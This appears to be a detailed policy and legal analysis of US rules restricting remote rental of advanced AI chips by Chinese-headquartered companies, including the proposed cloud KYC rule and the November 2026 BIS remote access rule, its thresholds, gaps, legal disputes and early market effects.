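The Commerce Department's proposal was broader in that it would have required providers to identify foreign customers of any size. That requirement followed an executive order on malicious cyber activity that President Trump signed in January 2021. A second part, on large AI training runs, followed President Biden's October 2023 AI order.

The identity provisions would have required American providers to collect a customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. Providers would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, using the same 25% or substantial control test. They could have designed their own procedures, but would have had to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and certify each year that their procedures were up to date.

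The BIS proposal would also have required foreign resellers to run equivalent checks. An American provider that received evidence that a reseller had not done so would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. This could have helped with Chinese customers who bought through intermediaries, because at least the reseller would have had to verify who they were.

A provider would have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could assist malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's identity and payment details and the existence of the training run. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately. Biden's order initially set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which would have excluded a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

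The rule would still have left several gaps for an offshore subsidiary:

- Beneficial owners had to be individuals, so naming them would not necessarily have revealed where the ultimate parent had its headquarters.
- A foreign subsidiary of an American provider did not count as an American provider. The customer's position might therefore have depended on which company signed the contract and whether that company counted as a reseller.
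- A regional cloud operator with its own chips would generally have been outside the rule.
- Chinese ownership alone would not have barred a customer. The proposal allowed the government to restrict accounts over malicious cyber activity, after an investigation.

Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy of the document from March 2025. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the original instruction to require reports on training, but the 2021 order still provided a basis for identity checks.

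### Privacy, cost and lost customers

Commerce received 21 comments on an earlier outline in 2021 and answered many of them in the 2024 proposal. But i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, responded to the proposal with "grave concerns" about harm to businesses, users' privacy and, ultimately, national security.

Earlier commenters had worried about conflicts with European data protection law. BIS replied that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, and it left out national identification numbers as unnecessary and too burdensome. Heim and colleagues add that European law mainly protects individuals, while checks on very large training runs would concern a few companies. They still expect disputes if American providers report foreign customers to the US government, and suggest that providers could instead report to the government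 of the customer's country if it is an ally.

Most commenters on the outline also expected substantial costs. Commerce accepted that some providers would have to spend more, but believed many already collected the required information. It offered flexible procedures, about a year to comply and possible exemptions for providers with good security practices. Egan and Heim thought their scheme would be fairly cheap because it applied only to a few customers at well-resourced providers. That reasoning doesn't apply to Commerce's rule, which would have covered a foreign customer renting a single small server.

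Some commenters predicted that the threat of restrictions would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. This objection applies especially to Chinese developers, who could already rent Nvidia chips from regional cloud operators in Malaysia. A rule that covered only American providers might have moved some of these developers' business to other providers without reducing how much training they did.

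Egan and Heim recognised this risk and recommended that the United States persuade other countries to adopt similar checks. Heim and colleagues suggested making access to advanced chips depend on these checks. A Malaysian operator that wanted new Nvidia servers would then have to check its customers too, even if it had no American owners or staff.

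## The US rule of November 2026 applied to a subsidiary's rental

Since 19 November 2026, a cloud provider that discovers a customer has a Chinese parent may need a US license to keep serving that customer, which it could usually do without one before. The 2026 remote access rule (RIN 0694-AK50) is an "interim final rule", so it took effect as soon as BIS published it, and the public can comment until mid-January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS (2026) noted in its announcement. WilmerHale reads that remark as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

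The rule adds two license requirements that matter for a subsidiary renting chips. The one in section 744.24 of the EAR depends on whom a data center serves, and the one in section 742.6 depends on which country the chips go to. BIS also announced in the rule's explanatory preamble that an older requirement in section 744.23 had covered some rentals since 2023.

### What section 744.24 requires

Section 744.24 does not ban renting chips to Chinese companies. It requires a license to supply a data center that does so on a large scale, or to start using chips for that purpose. A company needs a license if all of these are true:

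1. It exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country an advanced AI chip, a server containing one, or related software or technology.
2. The item is going to a data center outside the United States.
3. The data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, alone or together with linked data centers.
4. The access is "to or for" companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.
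5. The company has "knowledge" of this at the time.

The rule identifies the hardware by its EAR classification numbers, mainly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The chips include Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200. Foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts often fall outside the EAR, but that "de minimis" allowance doesn't apply here if the supplier knows about the restricted use. In that case, the rule covers a server that a Taiwanese company builds around Nvidia chips.

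Read literally, the requirement applies to any advanced chip going to such a data center, whoever will use it. If a data center in Singapore already rents 1,000 H100s to a Beijing company's subsidiary, a supplier would need a license to send it one more server for a Singaporean bank.

No license exceptions are available, and BIS will review applications case by case. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licenses, but notes that the rule does not list the factors BIS will consider. A supplier selling the same subsidiary even one H100 would still face a presumption of denial, so the subsidiary may have a better chance of renting chips than of buying them, even if it wants to rent a thousand.

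### The threshold in chips

BIS did not convert 12 million TPP into numbers of chips, but The National Law Review did:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

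The threshold is low compared with the reported deals. ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would be 108 times the threshold. Tencent's 100,000 chips would have been about 130 times the threshold if they were H100s. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that Oracle cancelled that lease in early November after US officials expressed concerns. Even the 2,048 H100s that one organisation can hold in AWS blocks are 2.7 times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license.

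A subsidiary could stay below the threshold with 757 H100s and still complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about 127 days, compared with 96 days on 1,000 H100s.

The threshold is based on capacity, apparently regardless of how long the rental lasts. Renting 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds it, but renting 700 for three years does not, even though the longer rental provides more than a hundred times as many chip-hours. A limit on total computing, like the one Egan and Heim proposed, would count the three-year rental as the larger of the two.

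It is also unclear what counts as "access". An on-demand customer might have permission to start 1,000 H100s but never run more than 200 at once. That customer is well below the threshold if only the chips it uses count, but above it if all the chips it could use count.

### One customer or all of them

Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data center. Each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, for a combined 15.8 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule is unclear on whether the data center must combine their totals.

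The control refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests a combined total. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centers to track computing "per customer group", meaning a company together with its affiliates. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that BIS wants to keep Chinese companies from using large volumes of advanced chips remotely to train advanced models. That purpose gives some support to counting by group, since ten competitors with 100 chips each are unlikely to train one large model together.

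If chips were counted separately for each customer, one company could stay under the threshold by renting through several customers that looked unrelated, so officials worried about this would probably prefer a combined total. The choice matters most for the big public clouds, which may have many small Chinese customers in one region. With a combined total, 38 customers with 20 H100s each would put a data center over the threshold. BIS has published an FAQ on the rule, so it can clarify points like this without amending the regulation.

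### Access "to or for" a Chinese company

The new control uses the same headquarters test as the 2023 rule, so a Beijing company's subsidiary counts as Chinese wherever it is registered. How far the control extends to companies with some Chinese ownership is less certain. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes it as covering customers owned or controlled by people or companies in China. Most other law firms apply the headquarters test to the license requirement and mention ownership and control only as things a supplier must investigate. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that the two readings may overlap, because BIS appears to include control in its interpretation of "ultimate parent".

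A Singaporean start-up with a 30% Chinese shareholder would probably not trigger the license requirement under the headquarters test. It might under Jones Day's description if the shareholder controlled the company.

The word "for" extends the control to customers with no Chinese owner. According to the preamble, it covers a customer outside the restricted countries that does any of the following:

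- trains AI models for a company from one of those countries
- participates in training such models
- provides AI models to such a company.

The first item covers an independent Malaysian firm that trains a model for a client in Shenzhen.

The third item could affect American AI developers. OpenAI and Google sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. If the models run on chips in a foreign data center, that computing might count towards the threshold. Suppose a developer serves its users from 5,000 H100s in Singapore, and 2% of the requests come from Chinese companies. Those companies use the equivalent of 100 chips on average, but any of the 5,000 might process their requests. It is unclear whether the data center should count 100 chips or 5,000.

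### Linked data centers

A provider cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting a customer's chips between buildings, because the rule adds together access across "linked data centers". These are sites whose networks allow them to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", as quoted by Legal 500. The link can be digital, so the sites do not have to be near each other or joined by a dedicated cable.

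A large cloud company connects nearly all its data centers in some way, and customers can often copy files between regions. That alone probably doesn't make the regions a "unified whole", because customers usually choose a region and their jobs stay there. Several buildings within one region are much more likely to qualify, since providers design them to work together and take over from each other when one fails. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the definition covers them and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers.

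The definition fits less well if the customer connects the machines. With a method like DiLoCo, a company could train one model on chips from two unrelated providers. The providers would not be pooling their machines, so the definition probably doesn't cover them. Even if it did, each provider would have to know about the other's chips to have "knowledge" that the total exceeded the threshold.

### What suppliers must find out

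Suppliers have long had to take obvious warning signs seriously, because awareness of a high probability counts as "knowledge". Under Section 744.24, a company sending chips to a foreign data center must also get enough information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether any customers are under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of persons in, or with a parent in, Macau or a D:5 country. According to The National Law Review, BIS added this to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spinoffs.

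If a data center can't or won't answer, BIS treats that as a red flag that "presumptively" gives the supplier knowledge of the restricted use. The supplier must then resolve the red flag before shipping, or get a license. Suppose a regional cloud operator rents 1,000 H100s to a customer owned by a Cayman company with undisclosed owners. In October, the operator could leave those owners unidentified and still buy more servers. Now the server maker may have to refuse to supply the operator until somebody identifies them.

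This gives data center operators a commercial reason to ask questions that used to be largely voluntary. The pressure is strongest on operators that need new chips, as AWS, Microsoft and Google all do. Suppliers have less leverage over an operator that already has all the hardware it wants, but that operator still needs authorisation to begin a restricted use.

The presumption applies when information is missing, but it does little against convincing lies. If a customer supplies false ownership documents and nothing else looks suspicious, a supplier that collected them in good faith can argue that it lacked knowledge. The wording on ownership also gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether a data center has to report a small, non-controlling Chinese stake.

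Under an "is informed" provision, BIS can remove a supplier's doubt by telling it in writing that it needs a license to send specified items to a particular customer or destination. This would be useful if the government learned from intelligence reports or another company's records who was using a cluster.

### Chips already in place

BIS can require a license even when a US cloud company in Singapore already owns all the chips a new customer wants. It treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as an in-country transfer, whether or not the chips move. This applies to whoever possesses the chips, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that suppliers that ship covered chips without a license must warn the recipient about the requirement.

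Data centers that were already providing Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at 17 February 2027 and stress that the data center must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. BIS did not define "significant volume" for this purpose, but judging from the rest of the section, it presumably means more than 12 million TPP.

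A data center without a license by the deadline may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the license would lift. The rule also leaves open what happens if a data center applies promptly but BIS hasn't decided by 17 February. Continuing the rental might put the data center's future chip supplies at risk, while stopping it could break a multi-year contract.

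The 90 days probably do not protect new or growing rentals. If a Singapore subsidiary was renting 600 H100s on 18 November and asked for another 400 in December, the data center would need a license before the increase, because it had not been providing computing above the threshold before the rule. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have a separate 30-day period to arrive under the old rules.

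### The exception for recommendation systems

No license is needed if the Chinese customers use the computing only for a "commercial recommender system" and the supplier reports the details to BIS. Such a system may "rank, filter, or suggest commercial products, services, or content to users", as TikTok's does when it chooses the next video. A system that generates text, images, video or other new content does not qualify.

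Because of the word "exclusively", the exception would not apply if ByteDance used a cluster for video recommendations by day and trained a language model on it at night. Legal 500 says the exception also does not cover systems that incorporate generative models, and companies increasingly use language models to help make recommendations.

Checking the condition would be difficult because a provider would have to distinguish training a recommender from training a language model, probably without seeing the customer's code. The monitoring methods researchers have tested can often distinguish training from serving, but a recommendation system needs both. The exception could be very large if BIS accepts customers' descriptions too readily. DayOne, which runs the two largest data center sites in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, which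 is probably ByteDance, according to ChinaTalk.

Katten also found that the regulation exempts recommendation systems, but its preamble says operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license. The regulation would normally prevail, but Katten recommends confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

### The separate license for five countries

Section 742.6 now requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even if the chips are for a Malaysian university and no Chinese company will use them. BIS chose the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

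This requirement does not apply if the final recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the chips, their TPP and the quantity. AWS, Microsoft and Google can therefore bring new chips to their Singapore data centers without this license, while a regional cloud operator with an Asian parent has to apply for one.

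The exemption does not apply under section 744.24. AWS would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Singapore to a Beijing company's subsidiary, even though AWS is American-owned. A regional operator might need two licenses, one to bring the chips into Singapore and another because of its Chinese customer. A single application might cover both requirements.

The country license could still favour American providers. An operator that has to wait for permission to import chips for its ordinary customers will find it harder to compete with one that only files reports.

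### The older 50 percent test

BIS presented some of its restrictions on rental as already in force. The 2023 headquarters rule, in section 744.23, covers chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. According to the preamble, the 2023 rule "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments in which the Chinese company is the recipient or end user. BIS says the rule also covers a shipment if such a company directly or indirectly bought the chips or was the data center's "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the "total compute".

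The older test can catch rentals below the new threshold because it has no minimum size. If a subsidiary rents 80 of the 100 H100s in a small data center, it has access to only about 1.3 million TPP but uses more than half of the data center's computing. If it rents 1,000 of the 10,000 chips in a larger data center, it exceeds the new threshold but uses only 10% of the capacity.

| | Section 744.24 | Section 742.6 | Section 744.23, as BIS reads it |
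|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2026 | November 2026 for the five countries | November 2023 |
| What triggers it | Large-scale access for Chinese companies | The destination | A Chinese company is the buyer or main user |
| Minimum size | More than 12 million TPP | None | None |
| Exempts US-headquartered recipients | No | Yes, with monthly reports | No exemption stated |

BIS's wording does not define how to measure "total compute". It could mean the chips in one building, all of an operator's linked sites, or the hours that customers use in a month. If a Chinese company rents every chip in one hall of a much larger data center, whether it counts as the main user depends on how much of the operator's capacity is included. It is also unclear whether two unrelated Chinese companies with 30% each would together count as the main user.

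Nvidia's demand that cloud companies get at least 51% of their business from outside China resembles this test, though nobody has reported a link between the two. Nvidia introduced the demand during the summer, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*. It measures revenue from all Chinese customers, while BIS refers to one company's share of the computing.

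BIS has a fairly good argument for its interpretation if the Chinese company bought the chips indirectly, since they were then "for" that company in the ordinary sense. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that a neighbouring provision from 2023 also expressly covers a Chinese company that takes part in a transaction as a "purchaser". Under BIS's interpretation, Aolani's order of 36,000 chips for ByteDance might have needed a license, as might the servers that Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered in quantities matching Apex's contracts.

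The interpretation is much less convincing for a customer that rented most of an existing data center. A remote user does not receive the chips, so it falls outside the EAR's definition of an end user. BIS had also published nothing before November 2026 that set the dividing line at 50%. If BIS had considered rentals above that level violations, its May 2026 guidance on companies with Chinese parents would have been an obvious place to say so.

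Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier data center deals "contestable". Large penalties may depend on them, because BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice a transaction's value. It can generally pursue violations for five years, so any since November 2023 are still open to enforcement. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to come forward voluntarily. Disclosure usually reduces a penalty, but it also means admitting to something that many lawyers thought was legal. Katten recommends taking legal advice before disclosing.

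### Five rentals by a Beijing company's subsidiary

Suppose a Beijing company wholly owns a Singapore subsidiary. Neither is on the Entity List or has known military connections. In December 2026, the subsidiary asks to rent H100s that a US cloud company has already installed. Each of the provider's data centers has 10,000 H100s and no other customers from a D:5 country or Macau. The subsidiary wants to train a language model, so the recommender exception doesn't apply.

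| Rental | Aggregate TPP | License under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s in Singapore | 7.9 million | No |
| 1,000 H100s in Singapore | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 400 H100s at each of two linked sites | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s in Singapore through an intermediary | 15.8 million | Yes, if the provider has knowledge |
| 1,000 H100s in Virginia | 15.8 million | No |

The provider can rent out 500 chips without a license because they are below the threshold and make up only 5% of the data center. But if the rule counts all Chinese customers together, another Chinese company renting 258 H100s would push the data center over the threshold. And if the data center had only 900 chips, the subsidiary would be using 56% of them. BIS might then argue that shipping the chips there had required a license under section 744.23, provided the supplier knew about the arrangement.

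The provider needs a license before it gives the subsidiary access to 1,000 chips, even though the chips do not move and only their use changes. The customer's parent and the amount of computing are enough to trigger the requirement, so the provider doesn't have to prove that the subsidiary is dangerous or is training a particularly advanced model. BIS could consider the model and its likely users when it decides whether to grant the license.

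If the subsidiary rents 400 chips at each of two sites, whether the rental exceeds the threshold depends on how the network between them is classified. Each site supplies 6.3 million TPP, about half the threshold, but together they exceed it by roughly 6%. If the sites are in separate cloud regions that do not pool their machines, the provider has a reasonable argument that they are not linked. It would need records to support this, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies to document how they apply the definition.

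An intermediary does not change the amount of computing or who benefits from it. If a Singaporean reseller tells the provider that the chips are for the Beijing company's subsidiary, or the provider can see that this is very likely, the provider needs a license just as it would for a direct contract. If the intermediary refuses to identify its client, the provider cannot answer its own chip suppliers, which then have to treat the refusal as a red flag. A provider that asked sensible questions and received false but convincing answers may not have had the knowledge that triggers the license requirement.

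The last rental is outside the rule because nobody exports the chips. The EAR define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country, and the due diligence provisions refer to a "foreign data center". A US cloud company can therefore rent out 1,000 chips in Virginia without the license it would need in Singapore. The Beijing company wouldn't need its Singapore subsidiary to rent them. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the position, but extending the control to chips in the United States would be difficult under a law about exports.

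The subsidiary could then generally send the trained model to Beijing, because the 2026 remote access rule formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. Restrictions on weapons, military intelligence and sanctioned parties still apply.

If the subsidiary rents 500 chips in Singapore and 500 at a linked site in Virginia, the combined total is 15.8 million TPP. The Singapore chips are subject to the rule, but it is not clear whether the Virginia chips should count towards the total, because nobody exported them.

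### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS's legal position is strongest for chips that have not yet left the US or a foreign factory. Congress has authorised it to control exports by end use, and BIS has long required licenses for goods that a supplier knows are going into weapons programmes. Section 744.24 works in much the same way for future shipments, with large-scale service to Chinese companies as the restricted use. The supplier needs permission to ship the hardware, so BIS doesn't have to treat the later rental as an export.

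The rule's legal basis is weaker for chips that a foreign operator already owns. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act, which treats a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer. On BIS's reading, an operator that stops serving a Thai bank and starts training models for a Chinese developer has changed the end use. The operator can reply, with support from BIS's own opinions since 2009, that it rented out computing both before and after, and that only its customer changed.

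WilmerHale says the rule appears to expand BIS's authority, because it regulates both the export of chips and a service that non-American companies provide. The firm also points to the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported and Congress has not passed. BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of its existing controls, which would make new legislation unnecessary. The Act would still remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority, and its general wording on remote access might also allow BIS to deal with the data center in Virginia.

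BIS can put considerable pressure on foreign operators even if part of its legal argument is wrong, because it can refuse them future licenses and, in some circumstances, put them on the Entity List. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS may also act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or downgrading their status under the export rules. Even a Malaysian operator with a strong legal case might give up its Chinese customer, because winning in court would not guarantee it new chips.

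Another reason the rule would be hard to challenge in court is that the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions companies normally use to ask a court to overturn a regulation. Companies could still bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS acted entirely outside its powers, but such claims are difficult to win.

If BIS tried to punish a company for a rental from before November 2026, the company would have better arguments. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the wording is genuinely ambiguous, and generally not if the reading creates unfair surprise. An operator that followed BIS's published opinions and first saw the 50 percent test in November 2026 could plausibly claim unfair surprise.

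## Arguments over restricting rental, and the first effects

The debate over whether BIS should restrict chip rental is older than lawyers' disagreement about whether it had the authority to do so. Supporters of restriction point out that a Chinese developer can train the same model on a rented chip as on a bought one. Opponents reply that a rented chip stays outside China, where its owner can switch it off. Both claims are true, so the case for restriction depends largely on what Chinese developers would use instead and whether anyone was actually monitoring the rentals.

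### The same computing by another route

BIS said the rule brings remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, argues in *Beyond Chips* that access to computing largely determines how fast AI progresses, so limiting an adversary's access has become a national security priority. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, made a broader case for export controls to a Senate committee in June.

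Supporters of restricting rental argue that it makes little sense to forbid a company to buy 1,000 H100s but let it rent them for years. Trade figures suggest that rental weakened the controls on sales. As the United States tightened those controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of its most advanced AI chips, according to the National Law Review. Some of those chips probably went on to China illegally, and others served customers with no link to China.

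People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That half, 700 megawatts, could power at most about 500,000 H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server and cooling. The real number must be much lower, because data centers also run online shops, video and ordinary business software. If a fifth of the power went to AI chips, it would support about 100,000 H100s.

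Smaller developers have benefited too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to around 2,300 chips. That is slightly more than DeepSeek used to train V3.

American policy has been inconsistent, however. In January 2026 the government reopened a path for H200 sales to China while Congress was considering limits on renting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes these as mixed signals about Washington's goals. It is hard to argue that letting a Chinese company rent H200s in Johor is too dangerous if the same company might get a license to install them in Shanghai.

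### Military users

Some Chinese organisations that have sought to rent chips have military links. In one of the tenders Reuters found in 2024, a Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China sought to rent A100 servers. Two months later, the Commerce Department put the university on the Entity List over quantum computing work with possible military and nuclear uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese entities use restricted GPUs on Amazon and Microsoft cloud services*. This suggests possible military use, but nobody has shown that the servers did military work.

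In a more recent case, from October 2026, a blacklisted university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought H200s, according to procurement records described in a Reuters story in Khaleej Times. A restriction on rental would not have stopped this purchase.

There seems to be no public case of a military model trained on chips rented abroad. BIS had already warned in 2025 that a provider might need a license if it knew the training would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The new rule mainly adds control over ordinary commercial customers.

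Supporters can reasonably reply that a general-purpose model has no fixed use. A company could train one as a shopping assistant and publish its weights, and the army could download them the next day. Even a careful provider would have learned nothing useful by checking the customer's stated purpose. This is a better argument for limiting the total amount of computing than any of the documented military cases.

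### Watching customers and cutting them off

Egan and Heim's main argument for allowing rental was that a provider can close an account but a government can't take back a chip. In November 2026, Oracle reportedly cancelled Tencent's lease of about 100,000 chips after American officials expressed concern, which supports their argument. If Tencent had bought those chips and installed them in Shenzhen, the US government could have done very little.

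Cutting off a customer doesn't undo training that has already finished. Moonshot prefers overseas providers for training, so it probably used rented chips abroad for at least some of the work on its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026. It will keep that model even if it loses its cloud accounts.

Customers and providers had also begun to allow for the risk of a cut-off. Under one proposal, Moonshot would pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, according to a CNBC source cited by Tom's Hardware. The threat of a cut-off is less useful if developers respond by moving to hardware outside Washington's control.

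The claim that rental lets governments watch Chinese developers is weaker. Such monitoring was technically possible, but Malaysia did not require data centers to disclose their end users. In late November its trade ministry still had no details of operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said most operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients. Operators that provide only the building and power for other companies' servers might not know who was using them.

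Nvidia probably knew more than the Malaysian government did. It required its cloud partners to provide some customer information, and now requires Southeast Asian companies to adopt its Fleet Intelligence tracking system to become partners. Since Nvidia profits from selling the chips, its monitoring is not a good substitute for independent oversight.

### Lost revenue, Chinese chips and smuggling

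Oracle stood to earn about $7 billion from Tencent, and Nvidia sold chips to operators that served Alibaba and ByteDance. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been among the most vocal advocates of letting Chinese companies buy its chips. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that Nvidia has warned customers about the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the government broader powers over cloud access and might expose providers and their customers to legal action. Cloud companies had raised similar objections to the customer checks proposed in 2024.

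The revenue argument is weakest when chips are scarce, as they are now. If Oracle and Nvidia can find other customers, they lose little. Small Asian operators that built data centers for Chinese clients have more to lose, but the revenue argument is about protecting American companies.

A more serious objection is that restrictions help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* that keeping the most advanced chips from China makes sense for national security, but that export restrictions are not enough by themselves. China has responded with an all-out effort to develop its own chips. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen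 in the near term, but thinks China's AI industry could later become less vulnerable to outside restrictions.

The rule may not speed up this shift very much. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese companies could supply up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including 1.6 million from Huawei. Demand is well over 5 million. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, new customers won't increase the number it sells until it can expand production. Beijing was also favouring domestic chips before the rule.

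The effect on software could last longer. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. Once developers have rewritten their training programs for Ascend, they have less reason to go back to Nvidia. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers.

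Closing legal rental also makes smuggling more attractive. Tom's Hardware reported that a B300 "rack" sold in China for $2.8 million shortly before the rule, more than four times the usual price of about $600,000 elsewhere. Traders started stockpiling restricted chips in November because buyers feared a crackdown. A smuggled chip is worse for Washington than a rented one because American suppliers can't easily monitor it or switch it off.

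But smuggling could hardly replace the largest rentals. Judging by the price, the "rack" is probably a server with eight chips, so 36,000 chips would take 4,500 servers. At $2.8 million each, those would cost about $12.6 billion, five times the reported value of the hardware in ByteDance's Malaysian plan. Smugglers would also have to get them all across the border.

Chinese customers might instead look for cloud providers with weaker checks. Moonshot has increased its efforts to rent in Europe, where the new country license doesn't apply. But the limit on large-scale service to Chinese companies applies there too, and European operators also depend on chip suppliers. A careless provider may escape notice for a while, but it will probably have trouble buying its next few thousand Nvidia chips.

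### A rule in the middle of a scandal

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American authorities reportedly suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The Commerce Department announced the rule four days later, and Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

Rush Doshi, who directed China policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, believes the controversy prompted the rule. The timing supports him, although the House had already voted in January to give BIS power over remote access. The timing also makes the rule's effects harder to measure, because lenders, customers and Nvidia were responding to the controversy and the Megaspeed investigation at the same time.

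Some effects started earlier. Financing deals for Malaysian data centers were slowing by 13 November. YTL Power, whose data center business is an Nvidia partner, had lost an eighth of its market value that week as investors worried about its exposure to Megaspeed.

### Halted shipments and refused operators

On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The newspaper's three sources did not know whether the halt was temporary, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore*. Nvidia declined to comment. Singapore's government has called such reports unconfirmed, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*.

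Much of this would be ordinary compliance. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to those countries unless the recipient qualifies for the American exemption, and few could have obtained one within a week. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that shipments already aboard a carrier on 19 November can still arrive under the old rules until 21 December. Nvidia would be going further than the law requires if it also stopped those shipments, or shipments of servers for AWS, Microsoft and Google. It is unclear from the reports whether it has done either.

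Two people told CNBC that chip sellers had warned regional cloud operators and similar companies that they would get no more Nvidia chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* says the warning came after the government announced the rule. Nvidia had previously limited such rentals to about half of an operator's business.

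The rule does not require anything so broad. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 80 of them to one Beijing company without reaching the new threshold or the older 50 percent test. In *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), an article on the rule's scope and limits, Chinese lawyers at AnJie Broad warn companies not to assume that every overseas rental needs an American license.

Sellers still have good reason to be cautious, because an operator's failure to answer questions about its customers can count against the seller. Refusing every operator with a Chinese client is cheaper than investigating each one, especially when another buyer is waiting. Refusal costs the seller very little money but could put the operator out of business.

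Uncertainty about the procedure made matters worse. One cloud executive told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for a license, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. VOA reports that BIS published further guidance on 1 December, confirming the 17 February deadline for existing operators.

### Credit and rental prices

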